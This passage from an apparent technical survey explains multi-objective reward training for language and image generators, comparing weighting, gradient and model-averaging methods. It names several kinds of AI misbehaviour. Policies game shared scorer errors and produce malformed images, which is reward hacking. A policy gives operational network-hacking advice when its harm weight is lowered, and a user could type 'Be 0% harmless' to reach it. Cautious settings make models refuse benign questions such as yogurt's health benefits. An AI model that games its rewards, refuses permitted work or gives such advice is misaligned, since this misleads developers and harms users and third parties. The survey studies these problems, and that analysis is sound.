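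Larger groups reduce this effect but don't remove it. One remedy is to add a small constant to each standard deviation. With a constant of 0.05, A's advantage in the example is about 0.62, because the harmlessness term shrinks to 0.01. The constant should be at least as large as the reward model's typical error.

Yes/no scores, by contrast, can't differ by a trivial amount. If a harm detector flags one picture in a group of 16, that picture gets an advantage of −3.75 on harmlessness, and each of the others gets +0.25. This large penalty helps suppress a rare harm if the detector is right, but a harmless picture flagged by mistake gets the same penalty.

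In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe images, with rewards for correct statements, for covering the facts in a reference caption and for fluent writing. They normalized the continuous scores separately, as Ban and colleagues did in their image reward, and report that this worked better than plain GRPO. Their full method raised a 3-billion-parameter model's scores on tests of correctness, usefulness and overall preference. An earlier model trained mainly for usefulness scored higher on the usefulness test (82.6 compared with 75.0), but its captions were more than twice as long and its preference score fell.

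An outside test gives GDPO less support. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared GDPO with GRPO by training a 4-billion-parameter model with each. GDPO's lead on helpfulness and harmlessness was about the size of the variation between runs. In mathematics, GDPO gave shorter answers than GRPO but was less accurate, at 59.4% against 60.7%, both below the model's 65.5% before training. Separate normalization is therefore a reasonable default when scores have different ranges, but it doesn't reliably improve every objective.

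### Easy rewards and conditional rewards

In the mathematics runs, models trained with either algorithm earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 updates, while correctness fell. A model can learn to stop early much faster than it can learn to solve harder problems. To counter this, Liu and colleagues lowered the weight of the length reward on the 7-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points. The model's answers became clearly longer only at a weight of 0.25.

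A more effective change was to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one:

length reward = 1 if the answer is short enough and correct, otherwise 0

A short wrong answer and a long correct one both earned 1 under the original rewards. When the length reward is given only for correct answers, the short wrong answer earns 0, the long correct one still earns 1, and a short correct one earns 2. The policy therefore can't earn the length reward by producing a short answer without solving the problem.

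With GDPO, the condition raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the untrained model's 85.6%. GRPO gained less accuracy, reaching 53.3%, and 29.2% of its answers were overlong. The condition also made the weights more useful, since lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

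The developer of an image model could apply the same idea by rewarding attractive style only in pictures whose fidelity is above a threshold. Ye and colleagues used a related condition to control caption length, setting the fluency reward to zero if a caption is much shorter or longer than the reference. As with a veto, the policy learns nothing from a conditional reward if every output for a prompt fails the condition.

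### How one objective can lower another

Even when the advantages preserve every distinction, raising the combined reward can lower one of its parts. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for when this happens. For a small step, the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by about 1 + η × (s − average s), where s is the combined reward and η, the size of the step, is 1/β. Multiplying these changes by an objective's scores and averaging gives:

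change in the objective's average ≈ η × covariance(objective's score, combined reward)

To predict whether an update will improve an objective, a developer can calculate the covariance between the combined reward and the objective's score among the outputs that the current policy produces for each prompt, then average over prompts. The covariance is positive if outputs with above-average combined rewards also tend to score above average on the objective. A small enough update improves the objective if the average covariance is positive and worsens it if the average is negative.

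For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into parts. Suppose fidelity scores have a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of −0.03 with preference scores, because the most striking pictures tend to have malformed hands. With weights of 0.4 for fidelity and 0.6 for preference, fidelity's covariance with the combined reward is:

0.4 × 0.04 + 0.6 × (−0.03) = −0.002

Training on this reward lowers fidelity, although fidelity carries 40% of the weight. With equal weights, the result is:

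0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × (−0.03) = +0.005

At equal weights, fidelity now improves. If preference has a variance of 0.05, its covariance with the combined reward is +0.01, so preference improves too. Two negatively correlated objectives can therefore sometimes improve together. In this example, fidelity improves only when its weight is above about 0.43, but this threshold moves during training because the covariances change with the policy's outputs.

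### Nine algorithms on several models

Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining objectives. Five combined the scores, including a weighted sum with equal weights, weights that changed during training and an adjustable multiplier. The other four combined the gradients, as the next part of this section explains. The main task was mathematics with three automatic rewards, for accuracy, conciseness and clear steps. They counted a run as showing *interference* if one objective fell from its peak by more than the noise and by more than 15% of its range while another improved.

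The paper tested ten methods, including its own, COVER, on three small models. Nineteen of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that declined each time. Eighteen of those runs used two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the other used the plain weighted sum on Qwen3-1.7B. Repeating the experiment with GRPO gave 21 cases, all but one on the Qwen2.5 models. Larger models showed the same split. Accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B, while Qwen3-8B improved on all three objectives. In these experiments, interference depended more on the model than on the algorithm.

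Lu and Jiang's theory may explain the difference between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. They show that training makes steadier progress if the model already gives the best answers a substantial probability and if updates to different parts of an answer reinforce each other. But measuring the second condition in a modern language model takes too much computation, so they couldn't confirm this explanation.

The reward for conciseness probably made the conflict worse. An answer earned it by being shorter than the average of all training answers so far, so each time the policy shortened its answers, the target dropped. With the weighted sum, Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers shrank from 989 tokens to 113. With a fixed limit, like the 4,000 tokens in the GDPO experiments, the pressure to shorten answers would stop once they were within the limit.

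The runs on safety prompts provide little evidence about harm. Lu and Jiang scored harmlessness with a classifier that detects toxic language, and the model scored 0.999 both before and throughout training. The classifier also doesn't detect a politely worded answer to a dangerous request. They measured helpfulness by word count, with full credit at 120 words, so the experiment didn't test the conflict between answering and refusing.

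### Raising a weight when the covariance is low

COVER uses the covariance rule to adjust the weights during training. After each batch, it measures how strongly each objective's score covaries with the advantages that drive the update, and it keeps a running average. If the average is below a target, the objective's weight rises:

log(new weight) = log(old weight) + step size × (target − recent covariance), or no change if the covariance meets the target

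Weights never fall, but an objective's share of the total weight can fall when another weight rises. When every objective meets its target, the model trains as it would on an ordinary weighted sum of the rewards.

On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the highest target for accuracy raised accuracy's final value from 0.358 to 0.435 and reduced its drop from the peak from 0.149 to 0.101. Accuracy's share of the weight rose from 33% to 74%, and answers grew from 116 to 189 tokens. Targets within the covariance's usual range made little difference. The targets that helped were so high that accuracy never met them, so COVER raised accuracy's weight at every step. In these runs, COVER effectively increased one weight on a schedule, and Lu and Jiang didn't compare it with a fixed weight of 74%.

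On an instruction-following task, fixing the weights at COVER's averages gave a score of 0.676 for following the constraints, compared with 0.714 for COVER, but the fixed weights did better on the word-count measure of helpfulness. The timing of the weight changes seems to affect the balance between objectives without improving all of them.

COVER also doesn't distinguish an objective that is doing badly from one that has no room to improve. Harmlessness at 0.999 has almost no variance, so its covariance is near zero, and COVER raised its weight at every step, from 0.33 to 2.25, with no effect on the score. In a summarization task, COVER failed to prevent a collapse. The average summary shrank to about four tokens, and its coverage of the reference fell from about 0.24 to 0.05, much as it did with fixed weights.

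The rule behind COVER also fails to predict some declines. On the instruction task, helpfulness had a negative covariance on 42% of prompts, and it declined. But accuracy in mathematics fell from its peak when fewer than 1% of prompts had negative covariances, and summaries collapsed when only 2% did. The rule applies to one small step in which each prompt's probabilities can change independently. A real update changes parameters that all prompts share, so improving results on one prompt can worsen them on another.

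### When gradients conflict

An objective's *gradient* is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction in which a small change raises the objective fastest. The gain from any small change is the dot product of the change and the gradient, found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. Two gradients conflict if their dot product is negative, because a small step along one then lowers the other's objective.

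Suppose a network has only two parameters. The gradient for helpfulness is (4, 0) and the gradient for safety is (−0.6, 0.8), so their dot product is −2.4. Their sum is (3.4, 0.8), which points mostly toward helpfulness, and a small step in that direction lowers safety.

The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) instead finds nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. Following this combined gradient improves every objective unless it is zero, in which case no small change improves them all. In the example, the weights are 0.16 for helpfulness and 0.84 for safety. The method favors the shorter gradient, which causes a problem late in training, when a nearly finished objective has a small gradient and dominates the update.

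Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO), correct this by rescaling the gradients first. The simplest form of GAPO divides each gradient by its length and then finds the shortest combination. The safety gradient already has length 1, and the helpfulness gradient becomes (1, 0). The weights are now equal, and the combined direction is (0.2, 0.4). Both objectives still improve in proportion to the lengths of their original gradients, so helpfulness gains four times as much as safety.

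Fang and colleagues propose ORPG, which handles conflicts by *projection*. It removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, then adds the results. The helpfulness gradient becomes (2.56, 1.92), the safety gradient becomes (0, 0.8), and their sum is (2.56, 2.72). If safety has priority, ORPG changes only the helpfulness gradient. The table compares the gains from steps of equal length.

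| Rule | Change in helpfulness | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the gradients | +3.89 | −0.40 |
| MGDA | +0.69 | +0.69 |
| GAPO | +1.79 | +0.45 |
| ORPG's projection, equal priority | +2.74 | +0.17 |
| ORPG's projection, safety first | +2.34 | +0.30 |

Every rule except the first improves both objectives. These rules differ in how much they improve each one, so choosing a gradient method also means deciding how to prioritize the objectives.

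### GAPO on helpfulness and harmlessness

Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B, a language model from 2023, with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. These are the results on the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts:

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Answers scored harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99.5% |
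| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |

Compared with MGDA, rescaling added about 2 points for harmlessness and almost nothing for helpfulness. The comparison with Safe RLHF is less fair. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already came close to meeting Safe RLHF's limit, so the multiplier fell and training stopped trying to increase harmlessness. A limit is supposed to work this way, and a developer who wanted a more harmless model could have tightened it.

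The scores in the table come from the models that supplied the training rewards. GPT-4o, as an outside judge, also ranked GAPO above Safe RLHF, but the comparison used only 129 prompts for helpfulness and 83 for harm. In another test, Li and colleagues multiplied the normalized gradients by a user's chosen weights. This usually did better than weighting the rewards when the weights were fairly even, but slightly worse when one objective had 80% of the weight.

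To save memory, they calculated the combination from only the last layer's gradients, so the guarantee that every objective improves doesn't cover the full update. Lu and Jiang's results are another reason for caution, because MGDA's accuracy on Qwen2.5-1.5B fell 0.42 from its peak, the largest fall of any method they tested.

### ORPG and gradients that agree

Projection does nothing when gradients agree, yet a long gradient can still drown out a short one. ORPG therefore rebalances agreeing gradients too. For each minibatch (a small part of the training batch), it works as follows:

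1. Calculate a separate gradient for each objective over all the parameters, with PPO's clipping applied to each objective on its own.
2. If the gradients conflict, use projection.
3. If they agree, build a reference direction in which each gradient's length is replaced by its square root.
4. Mix some of this reference into the ordinary sum. The reference's share is a quarter of the cosine similarity, a measure of agreement that is 0 for gradients at right angles and 1 for gradients in the same direction.
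5. Rescale the result to the length of the ordinary sum.

For example, if the gradients have lengths 9 and 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the reference reduces their ratio to 3 to 1. The reference makes up 20% of the mixture, so the final ratio is about 6.7 to 1, down from 9 to 1.

Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on helpfulness and harmlessness and averaged the scores over three test sets:

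| Update | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Sum of separate gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| Projection only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| Rebalancing only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| ORPG, with both | 5.59 | 6.90 |

Nearly all of the improvement over the sum comes from rebalancing gradients that already agree. The gradients agreed through most of training, and ORPG used projection on only 6.5% of updates on average. In the runs without rebalancing, the gradients never conflicted.

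Fang and colleagues used the same reward models to train and evaluate these policies, and they switched off the KL penalty for this task. Some of the higher scores could therefore reflect reward hacking, which an independent judge might have revealed.

On mathematics, with correctness as the priority, ORPG reached 66.7% accuracy, compared with 60.7% for GRPO, and its answers were about a fifth shorter than the untrained model's. But simply adding the separate gradients gave 66.0% accuracy and even shorter answers. All the versions with separate gradients compared length only among correct answers, which works much like a conditional reward. This restriction probably accounts for more of ORPG's gain over GRPO than its gradient rules do.

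Separate gradients also require extra memory and computation for each objective. Fang and colleagues tested their full rule on only two objectives. A developer could try conditional rewards first, since they need no change to the optimizer.

### Finding out whether training caused the trade-off

When one objective rises and another falls, the objectives may conflict, or the training may have missed a policy that does better on both. If they conflict, the developer has to choose a balance between them. Otherwise, better training can recover the lost performance.

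One policy that does better on every objective is enough to show that training was at fault. On AIME, the smallest model was less accurate and exceeded the length limit more often when trained with GRPO than with GDPO, so at least part of the accuracy it lost under GRPO was avoidable. COVER's gain in mathematics doesn't show that training was at fault, because its more accurate model also gave longer answers. The easiest way to look for a better policy is to test earlier checkpoints from the same run.

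Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B only for accuracy, which helps to explain why accuracy fell. This model ended at 0.535, down 0.059 from its peak, while the model trained on all three objectives ended at 0.359, down 0.141. General instability therefore explains less than half of the fall, and adding the other objectives caused the rest. But the accuracy-only model used about 505 tokens per answer, compared with 113 for the model trained on all three. The control doesn't show whether a model of this size could be more accurate in 113 tokens, so accuracy and brevity may really conflict.

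Agreement between the objectives' gradients doesn't guarantee a good policy, because gradients describe only the next small step and training takes many. In Lu and Jiang's runs, the gradients mostly agreed or were nearly orthogonal even while accuracy fell.

A more direct test is to sample many outputs from the starting model. Suppose the trained generator averages 0.7 for preference and 0.8 for harmlessness on the boxer prompt, and five of 100 pictures from the starting model score higher on both. A policy that produced only pictures like those five would do better on both objectives, at a KL of about 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20) from the starting model. If many prompts give the same result and people agree with the scores, the trade-off probably came from training. If the prompt describes a gruesome injury, hundreds of samples may contain no picture that is both faithful and harmless.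 That suggests a conflict in the request itself, which no change to the update rule will remove.

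## Choosing a balance between objectives

One training run gives a policy with one balance between the objectives, even if the weights change during training. The developer can't tell from that run how much harmlessness the policy would have lost by gaining another point of fidelity, so choosing well requires comparing several policies.

### Tracing a front

The direct method is to train the same starting model several times, changing only the weights in the reward. The first run might weight fidelity at 0 and harmlessness at 1, the next at 0.2 and 0.8, and so on up to 1 and 0. The developer then measures each policy on the same held-out prompts, plots the average scores and drops any policy that another one dominates. The remaining policies are only an estimate of the Pareto front, because better training could move the points outward.

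When weights are evenly spaced, several neighboring ones may produce almost the same policy and the next a very different one. It therefore makes sense to start with a few weights and use later runs to fill the gaps between the resulting policies. The number of runs also grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, there are 11 possible weightings for two objectives, 66 for three and 286 for four.

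Some pairs of objectives conflict so little that mapping a Pareto front is barely necessary. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) scored a starting model's answers with two reward models and counted how often both ranked a pair of answers in the same order. Helpfulness and harmlessness agreed on only 26% of pairs, a strong conflict. For summaries, quality and faithfulness to the original agreed on 44%, close to the 50% expected by chance. With a different quality model that agreed with faithfulness about as often, even policies trained separately at different weights had only slightly different scores. Measuring agreement requires no training, so it should come first.

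### Measuring a front with hypervolume

Researchers usually compare fronts by *hypervolume*. With two objectives, each policy covers a rectangle between a chosen reference point and its own scores, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, counting overlaps once. The violin policies P, Q and R had fidelity and harmlessness scores of (9, 3), (7, 7) and (4, 9). Measured from (0, 0), they cover three vertical strips:

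4 × 9 + 3 × 7 + 2 × 3 = 63

Without Q, the area is 51. Policy S, at (6, 6), adds nothing because Q's rectangle already covers it.

The reference point affects how large a difference looks. With the reference point at (3, 2), the three policies have a hypervolume of 24. Removing Q still reduces it by 12, but that is now half of the total instead of 19%. *APEX* (2026), a study of models that handle text and images, uses the untrained model's scores as the reference to show the gain from training, and an early checkpoint to make later improvements visible. Hypervolumes are comparable only when the scores, scales and reference point are the same.

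Policies that nobody would release can also increase the hypervolume. For example, a policy with a fidelity of 10 and a harmlessness of 1 would add 1 to the total above. A developer with a limit on harm should remove the policies that exceed it before comparing fronts.

### Policies that a weighted sum never picks

Suppose three trained policies have average fidelity and harmlessness scores of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. With a weight of w on fidelity and 1 − w on harmlessness, their weighted sums are w, 1 − w and 0.45. At least one of the first two sums is always 0.5 or more, so a developer who chooses the policy with the highest weighted sum will never choose the balanced one, whatever the weights.

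Weighted sums likewise skip policies inside a dent in any front, but other rules can select them. Scoring each policy by its lowest score gives the third policy 0.45 and the others 0. *Evolutionary Soups* (Kong, Staab and colleagues, 2026) uses *Tchebyshev utility*, which is based on a policy's largest weighted shortfall from the best attainable scores. With equal weights, that shortfall is 0.5 for each of the first two policies and 0.275 for the third, so this rule also selects the third.

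A good reply to this objection is that the developer could answer each request with the first or the second policy, chosen at random. The average scores would be (0.5, 0.5), better than the third policy on both objectives, so the developer loses nothing by missing the third policy if only averages matter. Lee and colleagues note that free mixing of this kind makes the set of attainable averages convex, although they call it an idealization for any single network.

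But users receive individual outputs. Suppose the first policy always draws flawless but gruesome pictures, the second always draws harmless smears, and every picture from the third scores 0.45 on both objectives. An equal mixture of the first two produces gruesome pictures half the time and useless ones the other half. If each picture must score at least 0.4 on both objectives, only the third policy's pictures pass. Mixing is therefore a reasonable way to balance qualities such as average sharpness, but a poor way to limit harm.

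### Making each run cheaper with multi-objective DPO

An early way to reduce the cost of tracing a front was to replace reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, train on the preference labels for one objective and use reward models for the others. With two objectives, a weight of w on the labeled one and the log-ratios defined as in ordinary DPO, the loss is:

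loss = −log sigmoid((1/w) × [β × (log-ratio of chosen − log-ratio of rejected) − (1 − w) × (other score of chosen − other score of rejected)])

Suppose raters found answer A more helpful than B, with w = 0.5 and β = 1. If A scores 2 points lower than B on harmlessness, the loss at the start of training is 0.13. If A scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, and training on the pair pushes the policy toward A more than seven times as hard.

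Each balance still requires a separate model, but training one on a safety task took 4.0 GPU hours, compared with 13.8 for reinforcement learning. For the six weights tested, the total is about 24 GPU hours instead of 83. In a test with simulated raters, the resulting trade-offs between objectives were at least as good overall as those from reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness.

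In theory, both methods have the same best policy for each set of weights. In practice, this method depends on a fixed set of answers, as ordinary DPO does. It also assumes that people's preferences combine as a weighted sum, and Zhou and colleagues tested it only with automatic judges.

### Averaging separately trained models

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) train one copy of a model for each objective and then average the copies' parameters. If a parameter is 0.2 in the fidelity model and 0.6 in the harmlessness model, a blend that is three quarters fidelity model sets it to 0.3. Two training runs therefore give a continuous range of policies, each of which takes no more compute to run than a single model. Ban and colleagues used one point on such a range when they averaged two versions of FLUX.2.

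In tests on summaries, the averaged models did about as well as models trained separately for each balance. On news articles, the area between the front and an ideal point (the hypervolume, where lower is better) was 0.367 for the averaged models and 0.340 for the separate ones. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 and 1.186. The method also worked on an image generator with 2.2 billion parameters. Two copies of the generator learned from different models of aesthetic taste, one of which had been trained partly on manga. Mixing 10% or 20% of the manga-influenced copy into the other improved the scores from both taste models.

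Averaging two models' weights works only if the resulting model keeps the abilities of both. If the two score 8 and 4 for helpfulness, a model with the equal average of their weights should score at least 6. This tends to hold when both start from the same pre-trained model and stay close to it, but it fails for networks trained from scratch.

Even then, the user's weights may be the wrong proportions for the blend. Kong and colleagues compared blends that used those weights directly with the best blend for each prompt, which they found by scoring many blends. The best blend raised the weighted score by up to 13.1% on a task that balanced helpfulness and safety, and by up to 24.7% on summaries. These gains are upper bounds, because a real system has to choose a blend without knowing the scores.

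### Combining models while they generate

A system can instead keep the specialized models separate and combine their predictions for each word. *Multi-objective decoding* (2024) does this by averaging their log-probabilities with the user's weights. This makes sense because, under the earlier formula for the best policy with a KL penalty, we get the best policy for the weighted sum of the scores by raising the models' probabilities for an output to the powers w and 1 − w and multiplying them. The result is exact for whole answers but only approximate when the system combines predictions one word at a time.

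Training takes as much computation as it does for parameter averaging, but every specialized model must run to generate each word. Evolutionary Soups takes the same amount of computation to run and makes the blend depend on the text. A gate like ArmoRM's sets how much of each specialized model to use at each layer. Kong and colleagues create a population of gates, change them at random, and keep those that add most to the hypervolume. The user's weights then determine which gate from the final set is used.

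On the helpfulness and safety task, Evolutionary Soups took 55 GPU hours, 25 to train the specialized models and 30 for the search, compared with 115 for separate runs at 11 balances. It did about 20% better on Tchebyshev utility than other adjustable methods. This fits the idea that weighted sums miss solutions where the Pareto front dents inward, but the method differs from the others in several ways, so the result doesn't show how common such dents are.

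The approach assumes that some blend of the specialized models will behave as desired. On a chat task with humor as a third objective, separate training runs for each balance still did better than blending, because each run could change the whole model.

### Policies that take the weights as input

The option that takes the fewest resources to run is a single policy that reads the desired balance in its prompt. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) expresses the balance as a direction, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity. With these weights, a long answer that scores 70 for helpfulness and 60 for verbosity gets 0.8 × 70 − 0.6 × 60 = 20, while a shorter one that scores 60 and 40 gets 24 and is preferred. During training, the policy writes 16 answers for each prompt and direction, then learns from the best one with the direction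 included in the prompt.

Each round of this training took about 60 GPU hours, and the researchers ran four. The resulting model beat a DPO-trained model on both objectives when scored by the researchers' own reward model, but was only competitive when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. An adjustable policy can follow its settings closely while still depending on how the reward model scores each objective.

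*Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* (Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called MO-ODPO. For each prompt, the method draws random weights for the objectives, adds them to the prompt and has the policy produce two answers. The answer with the higher weighted score becomes the "chosen" one for DPO. MO-ODPO used about as much training as two specialized models. Its Pareto front, measured at 11 weightings, dominated those of most alternatives, including Rewarded Soups.

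But when Lee and colleagues reproduced MO-ODPO on the 2023 language model Llama 2 7B, all the weightings gave similar results, even after four rounds of training. DPO uses only the order of the two answers. If one answer scores 0.6 on both objectives and the other scores 0.5 on both, the first ranks higher at every weighting, so the policy learns nothing about the weights from that pair. The method therefore relies on a starting model whose answers already make different trade-offs. The original work trained a larger model for longer and updated all of its parameters, and Lee and colleagues attribute the failure to these differences in setup.

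MAESTRO uses prompts such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and trains the policy with PPO on the weighted reward. Training on a fixed mix of mostly even weightings worked for helpfulness and harmlessness but failed for helpfulness and humor. MAESTRO instead shifts the mix during training toward the weightings on which the current policy scores worst.

They compared it with four other methods on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly risky questions, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives. Higher hypervolume is better, and each figure is the average of five runs.

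| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context: one model, with target scores in the prompt | 20.1 | 6.6 |
| Panacea: one model, with the weights set inside its adapters | 20.4 | 7.7 |
| Rewarded Soups: averaging two specialized models | 18.5 | 8.8 |
| Bone Soups: averaging two models trained on 70/30 mixtures | At least 18.8 | 9.5 |
| MAESTRO: one model, with the weights in the prompt | 9.0 | 10.6 |

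Separate runs at 11 weightings took 102 GPU hours, and MAESTRO matched or beat their front. *One Model for All* (2026) reports a similar result for another adjustable policy, which also followed the requested weights more consistently than separate runs did. These results are encouraging but a little suspicious, because a run devoted to one balance should do at least as well at that balance as a shared policy. The separate runs were probably not as good as they could have been.

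MAESTRO kept its lead when Lee and colleagues rescored the answers with reward models that they hadn't used in training, while Rewards-in-Context fell far behind. A developer starting now should probably try an adjustable policy first and train two or three separate policies for comparison. If the separate policies are clearly better, the convenience of using one adjustable policy is reducing quality.

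### Who sets the balance

These methods make it technically easy to let every user set the balance between objectives with a slider, but while some settings affect only that user, others affect people who did not choose them.

Picking one balance for everyone simplifies testing and makes the developer clearly responsible for the result, but it also makes engineers' judgments everyone's default. Rame and colleagues argue that fixing the trade-off before training makes it less transparent and can treat marginalized groups unfairly. Tracing the Pareto front at least lets the developer show which alternatives were available and explain the choice.

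There is a strong case for letting users control style. People disagree about length, humor and artistic taste without anyone being wrong, and a user who chooses badly gets a long-winded answer or a dull picture and can change the setting. One default can't suit both people who like bulleted lists and people who prefer paragraphs. But personalization can reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see, so Rame and colleagues support "personalization within bounds".

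Harm limits are different because the person who changes the setting may not be the one who gets hurt. Kong and colleagues asked their system how to hack an entire computer network. At the most helpful setting it gave operational advice, at an even balance it refused and pointed to legitimate security resources, and at the safest setting it refused without explanation. If users could choose any setting, they could get the operational advice by choosing the most helpful one. Kong and colleagues warn that anyone with the trained models could easily select a less safe version, and they describe their system as a research framework, not a recipe for deployment.

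Cautious settings can make a model refuse questions that aren't dangerous. This is the best argument for letting users lower the harm weight, but the remedy is a better default, since users shouldn't have to turn down a safety setting to get such answers. On BeaverTails, MAESTRO's policy was given a question about animals to hunt for fun. It answered at the helpful and balanced settings, adding a reminder about licenses and local laws at the balanced one, but refused at full harmlessness. Policies trained on HH-RLHF refused to list the health benefits of yogurt at settings that strongly favored harmlessness.

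Users can reasonably have more say over harms that fall mainly on the viewer. For example, a developer could let everyone ask for less gore and let adults choose more, up to a fixed limit. That reasoning doesn't extend to instructions for a weapon or sexual images of a real person, because the victim doesn't choose the setting.

Hiding the slider from users is weak protection if the training covered its whole range. With prompt-based weights, a user who learns the format could type "Be 0% harmless" into a request. With model averaging, the developer has to store a model trained only for helpfulness, and such training made a model much less safe in the GAPO experiments. A safer approach is to apply the same harm limit in every training run and let the adjustable weights cover only style and preference, so that the policy is never trained on the unsafe settings.

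A third option is a rule that sets the balance by context, as ArmoRM's gate does when it scores answers. In Kong and colleagues' best-blend test, the best proportions varied from prompt to prompt even when the user's weights stayed the same, which supports this approach. Users don't have to manage settings, but the rule fails when it misclassifies a request, and the developer still decides what counts as risky. The rule should therefore adjust the balance only within the harm limit, so that the same limit applies even when a risky request is mistaken for a harmless one.

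## Checking for exploited rewards and hidden losses

A policy trained on several rewards can raise all of them while its pictures get worse. If neither the preference model nor the faithfulness model gives a lower score for a sixth finger, training will favor a picture with one whenever it is also brighter or matches the prompt better. Adding another reward helps only if it covers a fault that the existing ones miss.

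### Errors that scorers share

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same quality. Averaging their scores cancels the mistakes that only one of them makes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much protection this gives. If J scorers make errors of equal size and ρ is the average correlation between those errors, the group is worth this many independent scorers:

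effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

If the scorers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four scorers count as 1.6 independent scorers and eight count as 1.8, with a limit of 2 however many are added. In a test of real scorers for text, four counted as about 1.5. The shared error does more damage as the number of candidates grows, because the top-scoring output among many tends to be one that all the scorers overrate.

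Comparing the scorers doesn't expose an error they all share. Three fidelity models might all give a picture 0.9 because it deserves 0.9, or because it deserves 0.5 and each model is 0.4 too high. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can distinguish the two cases from the scores alone. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as people's judgments, or further assumptions about the errors.

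Experiments on language models fit this account. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking, especially when their members came from separate pre-training runs. But some hacks survived because every member made similar errors. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group of evaluators gave a smoother reward curve than a single evaluator. Late in training, however, the reward still rose while accuracy on math problems fell. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that if an ensemble's members have no common bias, the loss from imperfect rewards shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of members, so four times as many members halve the loss.

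Combining rewards for different objectives can make each one harder to exploit, since a shortcut that raises one score may lower another. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that adding a preference reward to GenEval, the automatic object check that *Flow-GRPO* used as a reward, produced richer scenes and delayed reward hacking. Shortcuts still came to dominate with long enough training, so the paper recommends stopping early. Training reward heads jointly, as SMORM does, can also make scores harder to exploit, but it can't supply a judgment that none of the labels contain.

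### Malformed objects under every reward

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence from image generators in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Janus-Pro, a 1-billion-parameter generator, under four reward settings. The rewards included HPS, a model of people's preferences; GDino, which uses an object detector to check for the requested objects; and ORM, a vision-language model that judges whether the picture matches the prompt.

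| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, aesthetics | Correct objects, match to the prompt | Vivid, oversaturated |
| GDino | GDino | Preference, aesthetics, image quality | Simple scenes built around the objects |
| ORM | ORM | Preference, aesthetics, image quality | Simple scenes built around the objects |
| HPS and GDino | Both, moderately and more steadily | Less one-sided than with either alone | Still oversaturated |

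PickScore and two other scores that were not used in training did not rise consistently under any of the four settings. Scores in the HPS run began to collapse after about 1,200 of the planned 3,000 steps.

All four settings produced malformed objects, including distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To see why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which people had judged one fault-free and the other malformed. They checked which picture each scorer ranked higher, counting a tie as half right.

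| Scorer | Fault-free higher | Tie | Malformed higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

HPS did little better than guessing. GDino was right on 46 of the 59 pairs where it scored the two pictures differently, but it gave both pictures the same score in the other 143. When GDino's scores are tied, HPS alone determines which picture gets the higher combined reward, which probably explains why using both didn't prevent malformed objects.

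### A reward for the missing quality

Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward, in the last row, as the remedy. It uses an existing vision-language model with 7 billion parameters to judge whether a picture contains unrealistic faults, and the score is the probability that the model answers "no". Without retraining the model, they used about 200 labeled pictures to improve the wording of the question. A language model examined the pictures that the vision-language model misjudged with the current wording, then proposed new versions. One of the resulting questions includes an instruction to ignore deliberate artistic styles and surreal elements, so a six-fingered alien need not count as a fault.

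ArtifactReward was then added to each training reward. GPT-4o scored the resulting pictures on WISE, a benchmark that tests whether image generators can apply world knowledge.
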